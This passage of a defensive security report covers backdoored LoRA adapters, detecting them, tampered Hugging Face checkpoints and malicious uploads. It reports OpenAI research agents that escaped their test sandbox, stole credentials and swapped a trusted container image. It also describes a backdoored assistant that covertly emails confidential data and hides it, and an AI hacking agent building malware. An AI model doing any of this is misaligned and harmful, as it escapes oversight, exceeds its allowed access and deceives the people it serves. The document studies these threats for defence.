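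The Llama adapters also learned a different trigger from the same training data. In the two adapters whose backdoor worked well, phrases beginning with "per", the first word of the RFC citation, got 84% to 90% of injections past the classifier. Other phrases got 6% to 10% through, and citations containing "RFC" did worse on average than ISO citations. One of the random phrases meant to have no effect began with "perfunctory", and it worked 85% to 90% of the time. Lelle can't explain why one model responded to "RFC" and the other to "per". A list of probes that works well on one base model may therefore miss the backdoor on another, even if the attacker used the same phrase.

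The weight detector's threshold also failed when the adapters' rank changed. The one set on rank-16 adapters missed all three poisoned rank-8 adapters and flagged all three harmless rank-32 adapters, because the statistic grows with rank. A new threshold for each rank again separated poisoned from harmless adapters perfectly, though with only three of each per rank. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, so this problem is easier to handle than the one with the 7B model.

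TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in models, similarly concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures" (quoted in Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*). Khilar's experiments suggest that differences in training settings can be partly corrected by rescaling each model's changes to the typical size seen in harmless models before comparing them. Rescaling reduced the number of harmless models wrongly flagged from two of six to none, and the method still caught every backdoor in that test.

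### When the probes miss

Lelle tested one more trigger on the 1.5B model, a phrase twice as long that claims an administrator's authorisation and consists mostly of common English words. With 25 poisoned examples, it worked on 67% to 90% of injections in three training runs. Small changes to the wording often still worked, but RFC citations, ISO citations and general claims of authority each let through 3% or less.

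If the list contained the phrase or something close to it, the detector easily caught all three adapters. Otherwise, the outlier gap couldn't separate the poisoned adapters, at 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, from a harmless one at 0.029. The mean attack rate did slightly better, catching two of the three, with the third exactly on the threshold. The earlier result of 83% to 87% without overlapping probes therefore depended on the RFC trigger's effect spreading to other citations, and a defender shouldn't expect it in general.

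One way around the problem is to search for the trigger. Lelle tried this on a small scale with a program that tests 64 random prefixes, then changes the best ones a token at a time and keeps whatever pushes the filter towards BENIGN. It separated three poisoned adapters from three harmless ones without error. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the same idea to language models used as classifiers, and assumes that the defender has no training data, clean models or knowledge of the trigger. Both methods need the model to have a short, fixed list of possible answers.

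Another older method measures how confidently a model answers when extra text is mixed into the prompt. In the same small test, it ranked every harmless adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one, for an AUC of 0.0. It relies on a backdoor making answers more certain, but here the harmless adapters gave the more certain answers. PEFTGuard had a similar reversal on AdaLoRA adapters. A method that worked elsewhere needs testing on adapters known to be harmless or poisoned before anyone relies on its scores.

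TokenScanner tries every token in the vocabulary instead of choosing probes. It raised no false alarms on sets of 120 harmless image adapters with the same training configurations as the poisoned ones, a far stronger test than using four harmless adapters. But image adapters usually respond to a word or short phrase in the prompt, and testing every word one at a time would reveal much less about a trigger that needs several words together.

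Khilar uses the weights to suggest which words to test. The method measures how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token, and compares the result with a few harmless models built on the same base. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top candidate was a token from the real trigger, so a defender could start probing there. However, the tests covered only fully fine-tuned models, not adapters. Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion weights and reports that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

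### A topic as the trigger

All these methods look for a word or phrase. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these syntactic triggers and distinguishes them from semantic triggers, which depend on what the input is about. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) built an adapter with a semantic trigger for a Qwen model with half a billion weights.

The adapter makes the model act as an assistant for drug researchers that can search, save notes and send emails. If a message contains what looks like confidential research data, the model emails the data to an outside address and then gives a normal, helpful answer that doesn't mention the email. The plan appears in the model's reasoning section, which many chat programs hide. Kaplan used an email tool that sends nothing, and invented all the data.

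The software company Red Hat reproduced the attack in September 2026 and tested it with four prompts. The base model handled all of them properly. With the adapter, the model still emailed a colleague as asked and answered a public question correctly, but it leaked the data from both prompts that contained confidential results. Red Hat points out that a text search has no fixed phrase to find, because the adapter responds to ordinary laboratory language.

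The probe test from Lelle's study would almost certainly pass this adapter. Its probes are short phrases placed in front of unrelated prompts, so none of them would mention a secret drug compound. The statistics would also measure the wrong thing, because the visible answer is fine and the harm is in the email.

A topic trigger is easier to find by testing than a secret phrase because it has to respond to the victim's normal work, so realistic prompts from that work have a good chance of setting it off. A drug company could test with invented compounds marked confidential and log every tool call. Red Hat recommends test prompts with confidential-looking content and others that shouldn't lead to any tool call. A test with only public questions is easier to put together, but it would have missed the trigger.

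The tester still has to think of the right topic. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to find it automatically:

1. They take a public model that they trust and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers its layers produce, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. They run both models on a varied set of 5,180 other prompts and measure how far the activations differ.
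3. They rank the prompts in groups of ten, so that a person can read the ones with the largest differences.

The copy is trained on examples of the suspect's ordinary behaviour but none of its hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour. One test model had a backdoor that responds to gushing about Harry Potter. The difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts on those that triggered the backdoor, and 3.7 on those that came close without triggering it. A second backdoor, which makes the model turn romantic when a user admits to emotional distress, was less obvious, with differences of 7.7 on triggering prompts and 0.9 on near misses.

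These figures suggest that the method works well if the prompt set includes the trigger and less reliably if the prompts only come close to it. The choice of prompts also favoured the method somewhat. A language model wrote most of them without knowing about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. Each suspect model needs its own training run, which is more practical for a company checking one adapter than for a hub.

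No test covers every topic, so Kaplan argues for watching what the model does in use and comparing it with what the user asked for. If a user asks for help with a report and the model emails an address that nobody typed, that is strong evidence of a problem, whatever caused it. Kaplan's employer, Origin, sells software that does this monitoring, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. A company could also let the email tool send only to approved addresses, which would have stopped this leak without any detector.

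Obidov and Guo's input check looks for spikes at one or two tokens while the adapter is in use, so it is probably better at detecting an odd phrase than a topic that runs through a whole message.

### Testing the adapter as it will run

An adapter's behaviour depends on the system around it, so the test should use the same instructions, tools and base model as the finished system. Without the email tool, Kaplan's adapter could not leak anything, and the tester would see only sensible answers. The tests must also use the base model in the form that will be deployed. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an adapter can pass its tests at full precision and misbehave once the user has quantised the base model (stored its weights in fewer bits).

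The server must also run the same adapter that passed the test. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, has an option that lets other programs add adapters while it runs. The option is off by default and marked in the source code as for local development only, but Red Hat warns that companies sometimes copy it into live systems by mistake. Anyone who can reach such a server could attach an untested adapter, use it and remove it. Red Hat advises keeping the option off and loading only approved adapters when the server starts.

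Most of Red Hat's other measures also help keep unapproved adapters out. They would not stop a backdoor in an adapter that the company had tested and approved, so the company still needs the email restrictions and activity logs.

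## Checkpoints altered after publication and how the change is noticed

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, giving anyone who had tested and approved a model from the hub reason to wonder whether the next copy they downloaded would be the same file. The agents ran on OpenAI models, mainly an unreleased research model, whose hacking ability the company was testing. According to OpenAI, the agents escaped their test environment and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of solutions to the test.

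Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models. It is more definite about its published software packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run), which it "verified clean".

### What the July evidence covers

In its July disclosure, Hugging Face described using language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. In a later account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators put the total at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, recovered from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used. Hugging Face did not say in the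 July disclosure whether anyone also compared the stored model files with earlier records of them.

Logs can only rule out activity they would have recorded. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 510 files that its researchers retrieved from two public repositories the agents had used for storage. That evidence is independent of both companies' accounts, but it covers less than nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that "'No unauthorized package shipped' doesn't mean 'no write access existed.'"

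On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform and shared the credentials with other agents. On 13 July agents changed a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed merging the change, but it was never merged. OpenAI describes uploads of datasets, stolen data and new repositories, but no altered models.

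The agents also had little reason to alter a public model, because a poisoned one would not have helped them find test answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face is therefore probably right that its public models are unchanged. But the agents were willing to swap a trusted file when it suited their goal. Inside OpenAI's network, one of them got a software cache to store the agent's own container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the substitute.

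Better evidence would have to cover two kinds of change. Someone with a stolen token can publish a new version of a model in the ordinary way, which leaves an entry in the repository's history. Only the owner can confirm that they made each change from those days, and Hugging Face's advice that users review their recent account activity partly addresses this. Someone who controls the underlying storage could instead replace a file without adding an entry. To rule that out, the company would have to recompute the digests of the stored files and compare them with a list made before 9 July.

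That list must also have been stored where the attacker couldn't change it, since an intruder who can replace a file may be able to replace the hub's record of it too. Copies outside the hub help, and many companies keep models they downloaded months ago. Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, advises teams to back up model weights as rigorously as databases. Teams can use a backup to check whether a model has changed and to restore the original.

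### Digests, pins and signatures

The simplest way to check whether a file has changed is to compare its SHA-256 digest with one recorded earlier. Changing even one letter produces a completely different digest. The digest of the text `hello` begins with `2cf24dba`, and that of `Hello` begins with `185f8db3`. A match shows that the file has the same bytes as the recorded one, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. The recorded digest should come from somewhere other than the download page, because whoever replaces the file can usually edit that page as well.

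Pinning tells the download program which version of a repository to fetch. Without a pin, the program fetches the newest commit (saved change). Every commit on Hugging Face has an identifier calculated from the list of files and from the commits before it. For large weight files, that list contains the file's SHA-256 digest, so changing the weights changes the identifier. A pin should give the full identifier, since an owner can move a branch or a tag (a readable name for a version) to a different commit.

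A pin does not show who made a change, because Git, the version-control system behind these repositories, lets people enter any author name. Authors can also sign a commit with a private key, and Hugging Face marks the commit "Verified" if the signature matches a public key on the author's account. A thief who has only a user's access token can push a commit but cannot sign it with a key that the user keeps elsewhere. This protects people only if they notice that the mark is missing, which is difficult if the owner signs only occasionally.

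A signed model carries its proof with it, wherever someone downloads it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025, after work with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI models. The process has three steps:

1. The tool computes a digest of every file in the model's folder and lists them in a manifest.
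2. The publisher signs the manifest, either with its own key or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an account and enters it in a public log.
3. The user's copy of the tool recomputes the digests and checks them against the signed list.

The manifest also covers the small files, so checking against it would reveal an edit to an adapter's α value in `adapter_config.json`. The public log lets a publisher discover signatures that someone else made in its name. NVIDIA began signing the models in its NGC catalogue in 2025. A publisher on Hugging Face can upload the signature file next to the weights so that downloaders can run the check.

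A publisher can also sign a record of the base model, data and program that produced the files. Others can then repeat a step, such as a format conversion, and compare the results.

| Check | What a match proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The bytes are the same as when someone recorded them | The record may come from the attacker |
| Pinned revision | The hub is serving the version the user chose | That version may already be harmful |
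| Signed commit | The holder of a certain key made the change | The key's owner may be hostile, or a thief may have the key |
| Signed model with a record of origin | A named publisher approved all these files and described how it made them | Someone may have tampered with the publisher's own process |

All four checks pass if the first upload was harmful and nobody has changed it since. The malicious pickles in `test-lora-weights` stayed online for months, and a user who pinned the repository would have received the same malicious files every time. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) likewise notes that hashes (digests) show only that a file has not changed, so the user has to establish by other means that it was safe.

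### The conversion service of 2024

In 2024, HiddenLayer showed how a Hugging Face service meant to make models safer could have altered them. The service converted pickled PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, and the service would load the pickle, save the weights as safetensors and propose the new file to the repository's owner through an official account, SFconvertbot.

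HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes the danger of a conversion service that loaded strangers' pickles with PyTorch's ordinary loading function. A malicious model could run code inside the service, a risk Trail of Bits had raised about the conversion tool a year earlier. That code could have taken the conversion bot's access token and used it to propose changes to any repository under a name that owners trusted. It could also have stayed in the service and altered models that other people converted later. HiddenLayer stopped before taking the token, and asked whether someone else might already have taken it.

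The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. Microsoft and Google had both accepted its changes in some of their repositories, including the one for a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model.

A digest would not have helped the owner detect tampering, because conversion always changes a file's bytes. A signature from the bot would have proved only that the change came from the bot's account, which was itself under attack. Users who had pinned an older revision would have been safe until they updated. The service rejected converted files whose size differed from the original's by more than 1%, but a poisoned matrix takes up as much space as a clean one, and code already running in the service could disable the check.

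An owner could have noticed a substitution by loading the original pickle in a restricted loader and comparing its weights with those in the proposed safetensors file. Conversion should leave every weight unchanged, so any difference is a reason to reject the proposal. HiddenLayer points out that this comparison requires a program because people can't interpret the files by reading them.

### Mir2k: a change four days after upload

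The second kind of change came from a publisher who was hostile from the start. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious GGUF files, carried out on 26 November 2026. GGUF is the single-file format used by programs that run language models on personal computers. Düzgün, who writes for the security site Malspark, found five malicious models from two accounts.

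The larger campaign came from an account called Mir2k, which offered two "uncensored" models. Each file had a Windows program attached after the last tensor. The program gave an outsider remote control of the computer, stole browser passwords and mined cryptocurrency. Software such as llama.cpp reads only the parts of the file that the header points to, so the malicious program did nothing while the model ran.

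The other half of the attack was in the chat template, a small script stored in the file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) and KIberblick give the dates:

| Date in November 2026 | What happened | What a download contained |
|---|---|---|
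| 22 | Mir2k created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models people were waiting for | – |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploaded the two models | The hidden program and a clean template |
| 26 | Mir2k replaced both templates, twice | The hidden program and a template that made the model print a command to start it |
| 29 | KIberblick found that Hugging Face had disabled both repositories | – |

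Even after 26 November, loading the file didn't infect a computer unless the user also ran the command that the model printed at the start of each answer. The two models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November, out of 2,428 for all five. Düzgün calls these downloads victims in the headline but acknowledges in the text that the hub counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the program infected.

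Checking the file against a recorded digest or a pinned version would have revealed the switch on 26 November. The template is part of the GGUF file, so replacing it changes the digest of the whole file, even if every weight stays the same. A user who had pinned the earlier version would have kept a harmless template, along with a hidden program that nothing was set to start. That file would have matched its digest but still been dangerous to keep. Signatures would have proved only that the changes came from Mir2k.

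The length of the file revealed the hidden program. The header and the table of tensors determine where the weights end. If the weights start at byte 10,000,000 and the last tensor ends 5,500,000,000 bytes later, the file should be about 5,510,000,000 bytes long. The 11.47 MB program would make it 0.2% too long. Few people would notice that, and a 1% tolerance like the conversion service's would accept it, but an exact calculation would detect it.

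Checks that looked for familiar malware did worse. One of the files had filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. The other file contained the program in compressed form. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alarm. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which leaves out many language models. Safetensors files can't hide a program in this way, because the loader refuses a file whose tensors don't fill it exactly. They can still come with a malicious template in a separate file.

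Templates are easier to check than weights. Pillar Security notes that anyone who reads a template can spot added instructions, but few people treat templates as code. In January 2026, around 2,600 of the more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face had distinct templates, and third parties had redistributed many of these models with no reliable record of origin. A defender can compare a model's template with the original publisher's, or have the program use a reviewed template instead of the one in the file.

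The other account, timdedid, published three models whose template was designed to make AI agents download and run a script whenever the user's message contained "What is". ThreatRoundup reports that the three files were byte-for-byte identical, so a single digest identified all of them whatever their names. An exact copy was still available on Ollama, a different model hub, on 29 November. KIberblick confirmed the match without downloading the model, by comparing the digest in Ollama's listing with the one Düzgün published. Changing a single byte changes the digest, so this check finds only exact copies.

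Five models in 3.27 million is far below the rates that Zhao and colleagues or Ali and Case found for malicious models in general. The scan looked for particular tricks in GGUF files and would have missed a backdoor in the weights.

### Diffusers: a change between the check and the download

A repository can also change during a single download. Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which people use to run image generators, gets about seven million downloads a month, all of them possible targets. Like the transformers library, it refuses to run Python code from a repository unless the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) found several ways to bypass this restriction.

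One flaw was a race condition. The library first requested a configuration file and checked whether the repository was set to run its own code, then requested everything else separately. Without a pinned version, each request got the newest version at that moment. If the repository changed between requests, the library checked one version and ran another.

Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds in their tests. That is too short to target a chosen person, but some downloads of a popular model would fall within it. There was no gap when the files were already saved on the user's computer. The attacker would need write access, which they could get from a stolen token, like the 14 that OpenAI's agents shared.

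Pinning a full commit identifier prevents the race because both requests then return the same version. Comparing digests after the download would also work, but only if done before the code runs. A scan of the repository an hour earlier would have missed the change because the files were still clean.

The other flaws also arose because the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another. A pin would not have stopped them, because the two steps looked in different places and the pinned repository could already contain malicious code that the check missed. In one variant, the library skipped the check for models already on the user's disk. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), the entry for the race, lists version 0.38.0 as the fix. That version moved the check to the point where the library loads the code.

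Zaban and Shani also reported a related weakness in the transformers library, and Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it. After a user had agreed to run a repository's code, some loading functions fetched the code file again at the newest commit. If the file had changed, the library printed a warning but still ran it. The owner of a trusted repository could add malicious code for a short time, then remove the commit from the history. Someone reviewing the repository later would not find the malicious code, so a company needs its own record of the commits and digests it downloaded to investigate.

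### Subtracting the trusted original

Digests only answer yes or no. A mismatch could mean a backdoor, or only that somebody had saved the same weights in another format. If a trusted copy of the original exists, a defender can find out more by subtracting it from the suspect file, one matrix at a time:

D = W(suspect) − W(original)

Suppose the original matrix has the rows (2, 1, 0), (0, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 2), and the suspect one has (2.1, 1, 0.2), (0.2, 3, 1.4) and (1, 0, 2). The difference has the rows (0.1, 0, 0.2), (0.2, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0, 0). The second row is twice the first and the third is all zeros, so the difference has only one independent row, which means its rank is 1.

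Model files often store each number in 16 bits, and the rounding errors can give the difference between the original and altered weights a high rank even when the change itself has a low rank. The defender therefore counts only the singular values that are clearly larger than rounding could produce, and uses that count to infer what kind of change somebody probably made.

| What the subtraction leaves | Likely cause |
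|---|---|
| Zero in every matrix | The same weights in a new format |
| Tiny differences everywhere, no larger than the rounding step | Storage in fewer bits |
| Rank 1 in a single matrix, zero elsewhere | An edit to one fact or association |
| Low rank, such as 8 or 16, in the same matrices of every layer | A LoRA adapter merged into the model |
| High rank in nearly every matrix | Further training, or a different model |

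For a merged adapter, the subtraction recovers the adapter's change, which a defender can then examine with the weight detectors described earlier.

### PoisonGPT

The classic example of a small edit is PoisonGPT, a July 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. Mithril took GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact in it using a published method called ROME (rank-one model editing). The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, but otherwise behaved much as before. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with the "h" missing.

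The edit barely changed the model's benchmark results. On ToxiGen, a test of how well models recognise toxic text, the original and edited models differed in accuracy by only 0.1%. A benchmark averages over many questions, and this edit affected almost none of them. Even a general knowledge benchmark would probably include at most one question about the first moon landing.

Subtracting the original weights from the altered ones would have made the edit obvious. ROME changes one feed-forward matrix by adding the product of one column and one row. In GPT-J that matrix has 4,096 × 16,384 entries, or about 67 million numbers, roughly 1% of the model. The other 99% would have matched the original exactly, and the difference in the edited matrix would have had rank 1, apart from rounding.

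A digest comparison would also have shown a mismatch, but only for a user who compared the file with the one in EleutherAI's real repository. A user who copied the digest from the misspelled repository would have got a match. KIberblick advises starting from the link on the developer's official website instead of searching for a model by name. Following this advice would have avoided the imitation.

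### When there is no clean original to match

Many uploads are openly modified versions, so they are expected to differ from the original. One of Mir2k's models was described as "abliterated", meaning that somebody removed the direction in its activations that is linked to refusing requests. In its simplest form, abliteration subtracts a rank-1 matrix from each weight matrix it changes, much like the projection that Fu and Gao used to clean backdoored adapters. A low-rank difference therefore shows that somebody made a targeted change, but the defender still has to work out whether it is the advertised one.

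Subtracting the original weights from the published ones would have missed Mir2k's attack, because the program and the template were both outside the tensors. It could also miss a small poisoned change in a model that has had a lot of further training, because legitimate changes appear almost everywhere in its matrices.

Quantised files are also hard to check. Quantisation moves each weight by up to a rounding step, and attackers can choose the original weights so that a backdoor appears only after rounding. Closeness to a trusted full-precision model is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the uploader names the original model, the conversion program and its settings, a defender can repeat the quantisation and compare the results. The tensors should be the same or nearly the same, and a larger gap needs an explanation from the uploader. Without those details, it is safer to download the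 original from its developer and quantise it locally.

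## How Hugging Face handles malicious uploads

Hugging Face scans uploads and can show visitors results from five scanners, but Mir2k's first model still stayed on the hub for at least four days. The scanners don't block downloads. They also mainly check model files, and in several of the larger malicious uploads of 2026, the malicious code was in scripts and configuration files.

### From upload to label

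Besides PickleScan, Hugging Face runs a malware scanner on uploaded files and gives each file an "ok" or "infected" badge. It had its own internal version of PickleScan before it began contributing to that tool. Three outside companies supply the other scan results.

| Scanner | What it examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner | every file, reportedly up to 2 GB | known malware |
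| PickleScan | imports in pickle files | names on its lists |
| Protect AI's Guardian | files in public repositories | any way for a model file to run code |
| JFrog's scanner | model files and their configuration files | code, and what that code would do |
| VirusTotal | model files, datasets and related files | files that security products recognise as harmful |

Visitors see scan results on each file's page. A VirusTotal warning links to a public report. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI points to `mcpotato/42-eicar-street`, a test repository containing a file called `danger.dat`, to show what a warning looks like.

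The five results are not fully independent. When VirusTotal (2025) announced its partnership with the hub in October 2025, it was also adding PickleScan and ModelScan to its own service. An attack that PickleScan misses could therefore look clean in VirusTotal's result too.

Protect AI and JFrog disagree about what deserves a warning. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models is one repository, Guardian flagged 3.7% of repositories, more than 90 times the share that Ali and Case found to be malicious on the hub a year later.

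Most of this gap probably comes from the definition of "unsafe". Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code does, because an attacker can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog's scanner tries to separate harmful code from harmless code by extracting the code from a file, translating it back into readable form and examining how the file uses it.

JFrog (2025) reports that more than 96% of the models Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of their pickles were harmless. In the October 2026 audit, all 21 "unsafe" files were also false alarms. JFrog also says in its announcement that its scanner eliminates 96% of the hub's false alarms, a separate claim for which it gives no test results.

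Protect AI and JFrog both sell scanners, and each reports a figure that favors its own. Protect AI reports how many issues its scanner finds, and JFrog reports how many false alarms its scanner avoids. Neither reports how many malicious files its scanner misses.

JFrog's individual examples are more informative than its percentages. The hub labelled `zpbrent/transfo-xl` safe, although loading it fetched a second, malicious model. Another model, `MustEr/vgg16_light`, opened the Windows calculator, proving that a file can run commands. The hub labelled it only "suspicious". More than 28,000 models had that label at the time, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, so few people would have taken it seriously.

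### What a warning does

A warning on Hugging Face doesn't block the download. The hub's documentation describes a message on the repository's page and advises the owner to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository appears as safe again. This works for a developer who uploaded a bad file by accident, but the owner of a malicious repository has no reason to follow the advice. `test-lora-weights` was still available four months after the hub had flagged it.

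Many users won't see the message, because a program can download and load a model with one line of Python without anyone opening the repository's page.

Companies can buy automatic blocking from Protect AI, as Guardian customers, or from JFrog. JFrog's product is a proxy, a program between a company's computers and the hub that refuses models JFrog rates as high-risk. Everyone else has to read the labels, or run a scanner locally and reject files based on its exit code.

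Hugging Face has a good reason not to block every flagged file. If nearly all "unsafe" labels are false alarms, blocking would mostly cut off harmless models, such as the YOLO files in the audit. The hub could hold back a much narrower group, such as weight files that call `exec` or `eval` on loading, until a person reviews them. This rule would still have missed the larger campaigns described below, which did not depend on pickles.

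### No check for backdoors in LoRA weights

None of the five scanners checks the weights in a LoRA adapter for a backdoor. Hugging Face documents no such check, and neither Protect AI nor JFrog lists such backdoors among the attacks its scanner is meant to detect.

Both companies do look for "architectural backdoors", which are additions to a model's structure, such as an extra branch in its calculations that changes the output when a certain input appears. ONNX and TensorFlow files can contain them because these formats store the model's calculations as well as its weights. An adapter file stores only matrices, so it contains no calculations for a scanner to check.

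A poisoned adapter in safetensors format would therefore almost certainly get five clean results. The weight detectors described earlier need a new set of labelled adapters for each base model, which may be one reason the hub doesn't use them.

### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Soon afterwards, a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` appeared to offer the same model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the repository's page as a nearly exact copy of OpenAI's, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows, or `loader.py` on other systems.

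The Python script printed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested it checked the files for damage. The function instead fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led in several steps to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error.

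The repository's malicious code was in a script, so PickleScan had no harmful import to find. The program that stole the passwords was never in the repository, so even a scanner that read every file would have found only a script that fetched text from a website.

The attacker could also replace the command on that site at any time. The hub scans files when they change, so a new command would not have triggered a scan. Pinning a commit would not have helped either, because it would have fixed only the script, not the command on the site.

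| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April | An account called `anthfu` uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script |
| Probably 6 or 7 May | `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` appeared |
| 7 May | HiddenLayer found the malicious code while the repository was on the hub's trending list, and reported it |
| By the morning of 8 May | Hugging Face had removed the repository |

Before its removal, the repository topped the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The downloads would have averaged almost four a second. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims, but the false popularity probably attracted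 some real victims.

The six earlier repositories suggest a missed opportunity. Unless someone had already removed them, they had been online for 13 days when HiddenLayer found the fake OpenAI model. Their script had a different digest from the fake model's, so a list of known bad files would not have linked them to it. But both scripts fetched their command from the same address, so once anyone had analysed one of the repositories, a search for that address would have found all seven.

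HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and access key stored on it. Users should also end their open login sessions, because someone with a stolen cookie may not need the password or a second login code.

It is less certain who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) links one of the servers to malware that researchers attribute only to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. HiddenLayer calls the connection possible, and a shared server is not enough evidence to claim much more.

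### Models published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested malicious models on the hub. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool driven by a language model, in this case GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

The first upload, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, posed as a small language model and tried to run code in three ways:

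- Its configuration file told the transformers library to use Python files from the repository, which run if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`.
- Two pickles contained the same code, one of them in an older PyTorch format.
- Its chat template tried to run commands while the user's software was preparing a prompt.

Current software would have stopped the second and third. PyTorch's weights-only mode rejects the pickles, and transformers processes templates in a restricted environment, although some servers use software that doesn't. Neither safeguard would have protected a user who had turned on `trust_remote_code`.

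The code collected access keys from the computer that loaded the model and uploaded them as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would have allowed the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine, in what JFrog believes was a test. It published the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and its list of tasks, which helped JFrog work out what had created the models.

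The account next created nine malformed repositories that tested how a loading program handled them. Five hours later, under a new user name, it published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This model had no weights or pickles for a scanner to read, and Hugging Face showed no warning. JFrog's researchers apparently found the model even though their company's scanner, which runs on the hub, had not flagged it.

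Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day: the two models, the nine tests and two repositories set up to hold stolen data. It is unclear whether JFrog's report prompted this. JFrog found no data from a real victim.

Disabling the repositories probably also protected people who had already downloaded a copy, because the code sent everything it stole to the attacker's account on the hub. Removing `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` did not protect earlier downloaders in this way, because its script depended on outside servers.

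### Copied Qwen2 models

In October 2026, the firm Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts. Antipov (2026) describes the findings for the Russian news site SecurityLab in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The attacker disguised the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, hoping to reach people who run models on servers with graphics cards.

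The most popular one, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. A script in the repository installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as part of the operating system if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face's automatic checks found nothing. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise what the Python code did.

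The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though Pluto Security cautions that this is not a count of infected servers. Still, the evidence of real victims is stronger than in the other cases. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and the researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later.

Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the linked accounts. Another 19 repositories appeared within days. By 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy under another account was still available.

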